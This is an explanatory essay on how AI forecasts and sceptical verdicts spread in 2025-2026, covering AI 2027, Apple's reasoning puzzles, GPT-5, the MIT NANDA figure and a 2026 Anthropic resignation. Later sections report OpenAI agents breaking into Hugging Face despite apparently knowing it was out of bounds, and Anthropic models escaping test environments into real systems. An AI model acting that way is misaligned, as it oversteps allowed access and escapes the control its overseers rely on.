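In January 2026 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, the Daily Mirror, the business magazine Inc and the Washington Post published similar stories. The AI Futures Project listed three kinds of error in this coverage. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old most likely year with a new figure based on medians, which made the change look bigger than it was. Several presented the default date on the team's website as Kokotajlo's, when it came from Lifland's more cautious assumptions.

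By the team's own figures, Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Comparing the 2027 in the title with Lifland's new median would instead give a delay of eight years.

The team admitted that it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. The website labeled the default as Lifland's, but the team later changed the default to Kokotajlo's. Reporters made the errors, but a reader in a hurry would probably have made them too, because the team had published a year with the doubts in the introduction and the medians elsewhere.

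Some critics treated the revision as a retraction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies' promises, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built its national policy and economy around a fantasy. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who has called imminent AGI a distraction, was furious and thought he had accepted a false story.

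The charge about policy doesn't fit the dates, because the chip controls and Trump's revocation of Biden's order both came before anyone had read the scenario. Marcus also wrote that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was", although Kokotajlo still gave it a substantial chance of arriving before that term ends in January 2029. Marcus was claiming certainty about a question on which the forecast had given wide odds.

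### What did Vance take from it?

Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a New York Times podcast episode from May. The Star had described the scenario as fictional in launch week, but the Times headlined the interview "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Later that month Vance told Douthat that he had read AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and then Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

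In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critic who writes as SE Gyges argued that Vance had missed the warning about control and seen only a warning about China. Gyges blamed the text, in which the race with a Chinese company drives the plot and only the American AI ever turns out to be safe, so safety and American victory look like the same goal. Rewriting the scenario as a thriller made this worse. One defender replied that the turning point is an American decision to slow down, and that American AI destroys the world if the committee decides to race. Another thought it remarkable for a vice-president to consider a pause at all, because Washington had spent a decade wanting to beat China at every new technology. Gyges answered that a pause will always lose if politicians have to choose between it and beating China.

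Vance's answer is consistent with both readings. He accepted the question about control and did not dismiss a pause, but he hesitated because of China. His answer can't show what the scenario changed, because nobody recorded how he would have answered before he read it. In July, the White House plan still had "Winning the Race" on its cover, so if the scenario made him more willing to slow down, that did not change policy.

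### Why did so many people read it?

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Lifland told Filan that the response was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

The story's accuracy can't explain this early attention, since nobody could check a forecast for 2027 in April 2025. The standing of the people behind it explains more. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and resigned on principle, and Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario. In August 2021, Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario in which he correctly predicted, among other things, American controls on chip exports and training runs that cost $100 million. It never reached a comparable audience. But he had not yet worked at OpenAI, he had put less effort into it, and ChatGPT did not exist, so the comparison can't show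 whether his standing, the timing or the polish made the difference.

AI 2027 came out at a good time in 2025. DeepSeek had just frightened investors, and the heads of three leading companies were predicting AGI within five years. The team also promoted it well, appearing on the New York Times technology podcast Hard Fork and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and giving talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Lifland thinks Alexander's rewriting was probably a very large part of its success.

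The effect of confidence is harder to isolate, but this case allows an unusual comparison. On the same day and website, the team also published technical supplements that included the odds and doubts. Newspapers and politicians talked about the story, while the supplements remained obscure, though that could be because they were long and dry. Lifland says the team chose a scenario because it feels more real than an abstract argument and is easier to finish. Many readers then seem to have treated a likely outcome as the only one, as participants in Johnson's price experiment did.

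### Was it right to put a year on it?

AI 2027 argues that claims about the future are frustratingly vague, and that a concrete prediction lets everyone check later who was right. A vivid date can also make people consider a real risk. In the example with invented numbers, a government that prepared for the median year of 2030 would be too late 47% of the time, so it has good reason to plan for 2027 even if 2027 probably won't be the year. Lifland believes that people who came to AI safety through the scenario understand the danger more clearly than they otherwise would.

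In *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), Marcus argued against the forecast. He thought its aims were good but that it used storytelling in place of evidence. He compared it to an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people judged it more likely that a woman named Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. Adding detail makes a story more believable even though it makes the story less probable. Marcus found the supplement on superhuman programming thoughtful, but only one of its three forecasts gave even a 50% chance of superhuman programmers by 2027, and the story needed much more than that.

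His own arithmetic was less persuasive. He assumed the story needed eight unlikely steps, gave each a 5% chance, and multiplied them to get about four chances in 100 billion. That treats the steps as independent, but in the story each step makes the next more likely. If each step had an 80% chance once the previous one had happened, the whole chain would have about a 17% chance. AI could also escape human control without following the story exactly.

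Marcus's strongest argument was that stories like AI 2027 help OpenAI and Anthropic raise money and give hawks in the United States and China reasons to race. Vance's worry about China is some evidence for this, though he probably had it before he read the scenario.

AI 2027 claimed that superhuman AI was a serious possibility for 2027, and the evidence available in April 2025 supported that claim. Many people took the title as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive that year, which went beyond the evidence. Progress since then has made the sceptics' certainty look less justified than the forecast's odds, but even if superhuman AI does arrive in 2027, that wouldn't show that it had been likely.

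In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, the plan calls for a deal between the major powers and a slowdown that the United States and China could both verify. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and publish everything about their work except the models themselves. The team had failed to make this kind of long slowdown realistic in 2025. Verification is the team's answer to Vance's worry that China would not pause. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending a good plan even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

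On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI agents that attack computer systems. Two months earlier, agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This time Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, gave odds with his date, guessing that there was about a 50% chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028. He asked for far more openness from AI companies, and suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic should cut the share of their computing power that they use for AI research from around half to perhaps 10%. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that the senators split over whether slowing down would give China the lead, a question that Vance had been unable to answer sixteen months before.

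## How did sceptical verdicts gain ground in 2025?

AI 2027 was still drawing readers when equally confident sceptical stories began to spread. In June 2025 many people took a paper from Apple as proof that AI models cannot really reason. On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people, and White House advisers soon declared that warnings of rapid progress had been wrong. On 18 August Fortune reported that 95% of companies' AI pilot projects were failing, and technology shares fell that week.

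### Apple's puzzles

By 2025 reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 were scoring well on mathematics tests. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) suspected that some models had seen the test questions in training. The Apple team therefore gave five reasoning models puzzles that researchers can make harder one piece at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers, ferrying actors and their agents across a river, and rearranging blocks. The team analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size.

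Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models beat ordinary ones on moderately difficult puzzles, but both kinds got almost nothing right on the hardest puzzles, which the researchers called "complete accuracy collapse". In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks, which take at least 255 moves, and it still happened when the researchers gave the models the procedure for solving the puzzle. They suggested that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers, but warned that their puzzles covered only a narrow slice of reasoning and might not represent real problems.

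That warning was overlooked. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal covered the collapse and that critics of AI treated it as conclusive.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, yet the Apple team had marked models as failing when they didn't solve it. He also argued that the models reached their output limit, because each move takes about ten tokens (fragments of words) and the models could write only about 64,000.

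The table compares this argument with another. Its last column assumes, purely for illustration, that a model gets each move right 99% of the time.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens needed to list them | Chance of a list with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Below 0.01% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically none |

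The token limit can't explain failures at eight disks, because that solution uses only a small part of the allowance. Lawsen accepted this in a corrected version and argued instead that models stop before reaching the limit. He also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. He admitted running too few trials for a firm result.

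The last column shows how a small, steady error rate can look like a sudden collapse. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that simple multiplication of this kind fits real models poorly, because their errors are not independent. They propose that tiny inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong answer. Their formula, which has only two adjustable numbers, matched the accuracy of three models on most of eight repetitive tasks, in about 200,000 prompts, but failed completely in one case. If they are right, the models fail at eight disks because the same kind of error they make on shorter puzzles has more time to build up, not because they stop reasoning.

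Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in an appendix. They dropped the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but noted that models were already failing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In the 255-move Tower of Hanoi, the first mistake usually came around move 40 or 50, long before a model could reach its output limit. They defended not accepting a program as an answer by comparing the test to a handwritten exam, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student understands.

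Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reliably ferried 100 pairs across the river when the boat held four people, so the failures on large river puzzles were not evidence about reasoning. But the model still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise found that token limits were not the main problem. These results support Apple's narrow finding for the Tower of Hanoi, but not the interpretation that models cannot reason.

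### GPT-5 and the White House

People judged GPT-5 against the expectations its name had raised, rather than on the basis of a study. GPT-4 had been a large step up in 2023, but OpenAI had released several models since then, so customers had already seen much of the progress. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argued that OpenAI should have saved the name for the bigger models it was already signalling, and warned that policymakers would now believe in a slowdown.

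METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. The figure for OpenAI's o3, released four months earlier, was an hour and a half. This improvement of about 50% attracted far less notice than the disappointment with GPT-5.

On 9 August David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". In the post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced, he argued that warnings had assumed one leading model would improve itself and leave the rest behind, whereas the leading models were close together and kept overtaking one another. He acknowledged "strong improvement", though people now often remember him as saying that AI had stalled. He also wrote that the race was highly dynamic, "so this could change", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*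 (2025). He added that predictions of mass job loss were as overhyped as AGI itself, a claim that does not follow from close competition.

His colleague Sriram Krishnan, who also objected to AI 2027, went further and wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

Nothing that happened in August 2025 could refute AI 2027's forecast, because AI 2027 put the decisive acceleration in 2027 and its fictional companies stayed fairly close together until then. Sacks had a reasonable point against anyone who thought one company was already pulling away. But Krishnan treated the forecast as refuted before its date had come. Some readers had made a similar mistake by treating the year in the title as a promise.

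The verdict also came too late to have caused the administration's policy, because the White House had published its AI plan in July, before GPT-5 came out. The disappointing launch gave officials another argument for what they were already doing. It may also have made people less willing to listen to calls for preparation, as Transformer feared, but nobody has measured that.

### Where the 95% came from

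The most successful sceptical statistic of the year came from people who were promoting AI agents. MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) is a report by four people connected with a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for these agents. According to the trade publication PPC Land, they reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences.

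Sixty per cent of the organisations had evaluated AI tools made for a specific business task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put such a tool into production. Most of the 95% without one in production had therefore never run a pilot. Of the organisations that had run a pilot, a quarter had succeeded in putting a tool into production.

The report itself caused much of the confusion. It said in different places that 95% of organisations were getting no return, that 5% of pilots were producing millions in value, and that 5% of custom tools reached production, which are shares of three different things. Estrada (2025), whose Fortune article made the report famous, wrote that about 5% of pilots achieved rapid growth in revenue and that the rest had little or no measurable effect on profit. She also gave a sample of 150 interviews and 350 employees, which does not match the report.

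*The GenAI Divide* also used an unusual definition of success. A tool counted only if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so one that just covered its cost would have failed. The report described its figures as "directionally accurate" and based on interviews rather than company accounts. Headlines left out both the definition and the caveat.

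Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for a careers charity that urges people to work on the dangers of AI, gave the most detailed rebuttal. He calculated that 5% of 52 organisations is two or three companies. If it was three, and the 52 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere between about 1% and 16%. They were not a random sample, which makes the figure weaker still. The data can show that the headline was wrong, but not what the right number is, because Wiblin's preferred figure has the same weakness. A quarter of the organisations that ran pilots is also two or three companies, out of about ten, which is compatible with a true success rate of anything from under 10% to over 60%.

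Wiblin also noted that the writers were all developing or selling AI agents, that they blamed failure on tools that could not learn, and that they recommended agents, including their own project, as the remedy. They did not disclose any of this as a conflict of interest, though they may well have believed everything they wrote. Commentators who cited the 95% figure as evidence against AI were drawing on a report that argued for buying more of it.

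The report spread to Forbes, Axios, The Hill and Harvard Business Review. Technology shares fell in the days after Estrada's article, and people who already suspected a bubble had a figure to quote. Wiblin thinks the report contributed to the fall, which is likely, but investors were also thinking about GPT-5's reception, and Sam Altman had just told journalists that investors were overexcited about AI. It isn't possible to tell from one week of trading how much each of these mattered.

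In October researchers at Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, announced that 75% of companies were already seeing a positive return on generative AI. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) describes people sharing that figure as eagerly as others had shared the 95%. The two studies measured different things, so both could be roughly right. Someone arguing about AI could choose between them, as lawmakers can when Manski's rival forecasters each claim to be certain.

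### A sceptical account with its doubts left in

In the same month as *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) published *AI as Normal Technology*, a sceptical essay of more than 15,000 words. The essay rejects both utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as a separate species. It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict the foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat AI.

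Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformation of society to take decades because inventions spread in stages, each of which takes time. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides for the World Bank distinguish four stages: a new method, such as a language model; a product built on it, such as a code editor; early adoption; and the slower changes people make to adapt. A model's test scores don't show whether a product is useful.

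They also allow that they may be wrong. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself, and to make society better able to absorb shocks, because that would help whether or not AI turns out to be normal. A reader can therefore reject their forecast and still accept much of their advice. *AI is Not Normal Technology* comes close to doing so. It accepts that some of their policy conclusions may be correct, but objects that effects that start gradually may not stay gradual, so a slow start doesn't make AI like earlier technologies.

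"AI as Normal Technology" did well for a long essay. The argument was presented at the World Bank, and Narayanan and Kapoor are turning it into a book. A reviewer in Jotwell, where law professors recommend one another's work, thought the title could become a catchphrase but expected people to misread it and ask how anyone could call such a technology normal. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to what they had meant. Like the AI 2027 team, they had put their boldest words in the title and the qualifications in the text.

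### Why the verdicts spread

The sceptics had considerable standing. Apple makes some of the world's best-known technology, Sacks spoke from the White House, and journalists called the NANDA report "the MIT study" even though it had not been through academic review. Many people would have ignored a report based on the same 52 interviews if it had come from an unknown consultancy.

Timing probably helped the 95% figure most. The report dates from July, but it became famous only after Estrada's article, when readers were already disappointed with GPT-5. A large business magazine also helped by bringing the figure to people who would never have looked for the report. They could not easily have checked it, because the link led to a form that asked for personal details, as Raynovich (2025) complained in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, the price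 of a lottery ticket was enough to stop most people from checking an adviser, and the form was a greater obstacle.

The truth of the sceptical claims was a smaller factor in their spread. Apple's researchers had found a real weakness, and many companies were struggling to profit from AI, but the careful versions of both findings interested mainly specialists.

It is harder to attribute the failure rate's influence to confidence alone, because the NANDA report contained another finding that was just as bold. Workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. Fortune (2025) published a piece about this "shadow AI economy" the day after Estrada's article appeared in the same magazine. The number was as striking, but people remembered the failure rate. Bad news about an expensive technology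 seems to have appealed more than evidence that employees liked it. That fits Audétat's account of the forecast about 47% of jobs, in which the alarming figure prevailed.

### What 2026 has overtaken

Later results count against the claim that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) records how models did on 100 questions from a workshop. After the first round, 41 were unsolved by any model. After two more rounds with stronger models, only two were still unsolved, and in September Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85 in a single attempt.

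Apple's narrower finding needs more careful treatment. Researchers still use the Tower of Hanoi to study how models go wrong over long sequences without tools, as in *LEAD* (2026). But Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that a system can get around this weakness. Using relatively small models, they solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. They asked repeatedly for each move and accepted an answer only when it was several votes ahead of any other. By their formula, if single answers are right 99% of the time and the required lead is four votes, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 100 million moves.

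The slowdown that people inferred from GPT-5 did not happen, and by November 2026 METR's estimates pointed to faster progress. This shows that Krishnan had no grounds for calling the idea of imminent AGI disproved, though it does not show that AGI is imminent. Sacks's observation has held up better, because the leading companies are still overtaking one another.

Nobody had established the 95% figure, so there was no finding for later results to overtake. The projects it covered also used models that companies have since replaced, so even a sound figure from early 2025 would be a poor guide now.

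Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow gains in finished output still holds. A model that writes a contract or a program in minutes speeds up one stage of the work, but someone still has to check the result, fit it into the firm's existing work and persuade customers to pay for it. Higher test scores don't shorten those stages by themselves. The strongest objection is that AI may come to do them too, and the essay's forecast of decades depends on how soon that happens.

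## Why did one resignation in September 2026 reach Congress when earlier warnings did not?

A famous company, a White House adviser and a large business magazine backed the sceptical verdicts of 2025. The most widely read warning about AI in 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, an almost unknown 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. Politicians had mostly taken little notice when better-known people left AI companies with similar warnings, but senators from both parties responded to Coxon within two days.

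### The first five days

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, he also accused executives of using sensible-sounding phrases with the press while they "express fear privately". He thought the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

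Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers saw the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. Coxon did not think private companies should make that choice alone.

Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

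By the next afternoon politicians had joined in. The Democratic senator Chris Murphy described a "blind race to build a death machine first" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *We're living in an AI twilight zone*). Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a briefing on the dangers. Most surprisingly, Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had said America must beat China, called the risks frightening and said AI needed guardrails. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

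Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. As paddo notes, they agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training, and he left Anthropic to set its own pace, with outside evaluators watching. By then Coxon's first post had 169 million views.

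### What earlier insiders had said

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Coxon's thread with several earlier warnings, of which three are the most useful comparisons.

| Date | Who gave the warning | What they said | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, on leaving OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
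| July 2026 | More than 1,100 staff of AI companies | The US government should support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development | Not a single post |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, on leaving Anthropic | People building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | 169 million in five days |

Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's. The ratio is only a rough measure of interest because view counts on X depend on which posts its software shows people, but no plausible correction would remove a gap that large.

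The warnings differed somewhat, though. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but its best-remembered line is a complaint about one company's priorities, which a reader not already worried about AI could take for an office dispute. Sharma's letter was vaguer. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that the peril came not just from AI or bioweapons but from "a whole series of interconnected crises", which he explained in a footnote about a "poly-crisis" and a book on a philosophy called CosmoErotic Humanism.

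The July letter is the best comparison, because it came only two months before the thread and its signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, had far more standing than Coxon. But they asked for government support for tools, which is hard to turn into a headline. In a reply to Coxon reproduced in The Code, an Anthropic safety researcher who had signed the letter wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and that this had been the point of the letter. Few outsiders would have understood that from a phrase like "deliberately pacing".

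### How confident was Coxon?

Coxon and Hubinger, like Irving, each stated an uncertain forecast bluntly. Coxon was confident about only part of his story. He flatly predicted that AI models "will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything", but he wrote only that extinction could happen, and he attributed that belief to the people building AI. Hubinger's figure left a chance of up to 90% that humanity would survive the decade.

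Readers soon dropped the "could". Garfinkle wrote in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (2026) that Coxon had said "in no uncertain terms" that AI was dooming everyone. The computer scientist Newport found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation. He titled his article *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which presented a personal estimate of risk as a company's threat. Participants in Johnson's price experiment had treated a 75% chance as a certainty, but Hubinger's number could be as low as 11%. People probably remembered it because they keep unlikely outcomes in mind when those outcomes are dangerous.

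The case only partly supports the idea that confident narratives gain influence. Bluntly stating that a catastrophe was possible was enough, and readers took it as certain. Coxon's thread would probably have drawn little attention if it had been as vague as Sharma's warning, but more than the wording had changed since February.

### Colleagues who agreed

paddo gives the most weight to the replies, because people still inside the companies confirmed the account, while after earlier resignations they had mostly kept quiet. A departing employee may have a grudge, but Hubinger had a job to lose and was describing the weakness of his own department's work. His reply gave a neutral reader good reason to take the claim more seriously.

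According to paddo, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade. The term comes from the economist Timur Kuran's work on why revolutions surprise nearly everyone. People often hide their real opinions because they would suffer for voicing them alone. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before they feel safe doing so.

Suppose a company has ten worried researchers. The first will speak whatever the others do, the second needs one other person to have spoken, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Once the first speaks, the second follows, then the third, until all ten have spoken. Another company is identical except that its second researcher also needs two others to have spoken, so the first speaks and nobody follows. Outsiders see ten alarmed researchers at one company and one eccentric at the other,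 although private opinions are the same at both.

This would explain why one resignation could set off a chain of agreement when similar ones had not. It also fits Coxon's claim that executives were more frightened than they let on. But much of the fear was already public. Company heads had signed the 2023 extinction statement, Amodei had given interviews about the danger for years, and more than 1,100 staff had signed the July letter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to Coxon by calling for "extreme caution", but he had signed the letter two months earlier. Only a few of the people who replied in the first days are known by name, so the known chain of agreement was also short. Hubinger added a number and the admission that there was no adequate plan, which probably interested journalists more than another signature would have.

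Nobody can say how many of the views resulted from the replies, because the thread and Hubinger's answer spread together over the same night.

### The break-ins of the summer

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. About a week after OpenAI announced this, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems. The Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) reported Coxon's resignation alongside these events. Before that summer, the claim that AI could escape control was an argument about the future, but now people could point to a recent example that would have been a crime if a person had done it.

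Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In his view, the Hugging Face incident and the year's advances in mathematics dried the ground. But he doubts that the incident supports Coxon's forecast. The agents were trying to finish the task people had given them, using skills nobody knew they had, and he thinks this is a long way from independent machines turning on humanity. One of his readers replied that investigators had found the agents knew the hacking was out of bounds, and that "doing what we told them" is little comfort when people will sometimes give bad instructions. The reader has the stronger argument about control, but the incident is still weak evidence about extinction.

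The break-ins can explain why Coxon's warning reached Congress when Leike's and Sharma's did not. They don't explain why the July letter failed to, since it also came after OpenAI's models had reportedly escaped a test environment. Perhaps people needed the summer's further disclosures before the danger seemed like a pattern, or perhaps one man leaving his job makes a better story than a letter from a thousand people.

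### A planned launch

Coxon publicised his resignation through the press as well as in his own thread. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that specialise in AI policy shared the thread within a quarter of an hour. He gave interviews the same day. AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, also happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast that day. The singer Sheryl Crow later urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

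Lambert thinks Coxon probably asked safety groups for help in advance, as people with a message normally do, and that politicians then took up an issue that was already gaining attention. Nobody involved seems to have expected what followed. This explanation is more modest and more convincing than that of some sceptics, who see a coordinated political campaign. Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, on the conservative site Townhall, suggested that the story had become "a Lot More Complicated".

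Promotion got the thread its first readers, but campaigners had organised many launches before. Companies organise them too, and paddo points out that Amodei's essay came out in the same news cycle as statements from several other chief executives. A planned exclusive might turn one million views into ten million, but it seems unlikely to account for 169 million.

### The election and the data centres

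When Sharma resigned in February 2026, American opinion was just turning against data centres. Lichtenberg reports that, according to pollsters, an even three-way split became majority opposition in February and March. By September, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices, and at least 71% in two other polls opposed a data centre near their homes. The governors of Texas, a Republican, and Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had both welcomed the industry but by then had moved to pause or restrict building.

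VandeHei and Allen reported that AI companies most feared both parties rushing to slow the technology before the November congressional elections. Leike had also resigned about six months before a presidential election, so an approaching election is not enough to make politicians listen. The difference in 2026 was that many voters already had a complaint about AI, even if it was about their electricity bills. A senator who agreed with Coxon could sound concerned about AI without taking a position on any particular data centre.

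This explains the speed of the reaction in Congress better than it explains the number of views. It also fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window, since Coxon gave several politicians an occasion to promote remedies they already had. Lieu was renewing an old proposal, and Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence.

No single explanation is enough, and we can't measure how much each one mattered from a single case. Chance may also have played a part. In an information cascade, people copy the conclusions that others before them appear to have reached, and Lichtenberg notes that cascades often start from trivial events, such as which account shares a post first. The summer's break-ins and the anger about data centres seem to have made a large response possible, while the plain wording, the lone resignation and Hubinger's number made Coxon's warning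 the one that triggered it.

### What the critics said

Coxon's critics first questioned his standing to make these claims. By his own account he had been at Anthropic for four months (some critics said six weeks), and he worked on pretraining, not safety. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors (Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026)), but he worried that pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. That is a weaker charge than "neither company is acting responsibly", and people who read only the thread would not have known it.

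Coxon's defenders reply that his tenure hardly matters when people who do work on safety confirmed the substance of what he said. Those people confirmed at least that they share his fear, but it is unclear how many of "the people building AI" do. Lambert, who thinks Coxon is sincere, believes a substantial group at the leading companies holds similar views but isn't sure it is a majority. He adds that some staff live in a closed, almost religious atmosphere, and that forecasting AI's progress well so far doesn't make them right about what comes next.

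The 10% figure has the same weakness, because Hubinger gave a personal estimate with no method that anyone could check. It implies far more danger than the typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected, even for a lesser disaster by 2100. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". But Lambert thinks complete extinction is so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing. That is a personal estimate too, which is a reason to treat every such figure as a report of how worried someone is, not as a measurement.

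In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains more broadly that the industry has taught the public to see its engineers as geniuses beyond ordinary understanding, so journalists take their prophecies on trust. He has a point about expertise, because knowing how to train a model is different from knowing how societies fail. His argument is weaker when he treats the warning as the industry's own, since Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were already giving it from outside the industry in 2014.

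### Does fear sell the product?

The most common charge against Coxon was that warnings of doom are advertising. Fortune (2026) reported that sceptics saw the companies' talk of danger as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, makes the best version of this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. The companies need investors to believe that AI is the most powerful technology in history, and saying it could end civilisation supports that belief. Customers may also conclude that such a powerful technology can handle routine tasks like answering emails. Serazio doesn't accuse Coxon of lying. He thinks the warning works as a pitch whether or not the speaker intends it, and that the risk can still be real.

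Coxon had denied in the thread that it was a "marketing stunt". He said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which weakens the defence a little, but someone who wanted to raise OpenAI's valuation would be unlikely to accuse it of gambling with people's lives.

Serazio's version of the claim that fear is marketing does not depend on motive, so Coxon's sacrifice can't refute it. The companies' behaviour is better evidence against it. VandeHei and Allen described them as in "full panic" over the public mood even before the thread. Within a week Sam Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, citing safety concerns. Neither fits a successful sales campaign. Fear may still attract investors while it puts off customers, and the companies may lose less from public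 distrust than they gain in capital. It should be possible to measure whether share prices or sales rise after a warning of extinction, but nobody has done so, and the claim remains a guess.

### Did anyone change their mind?

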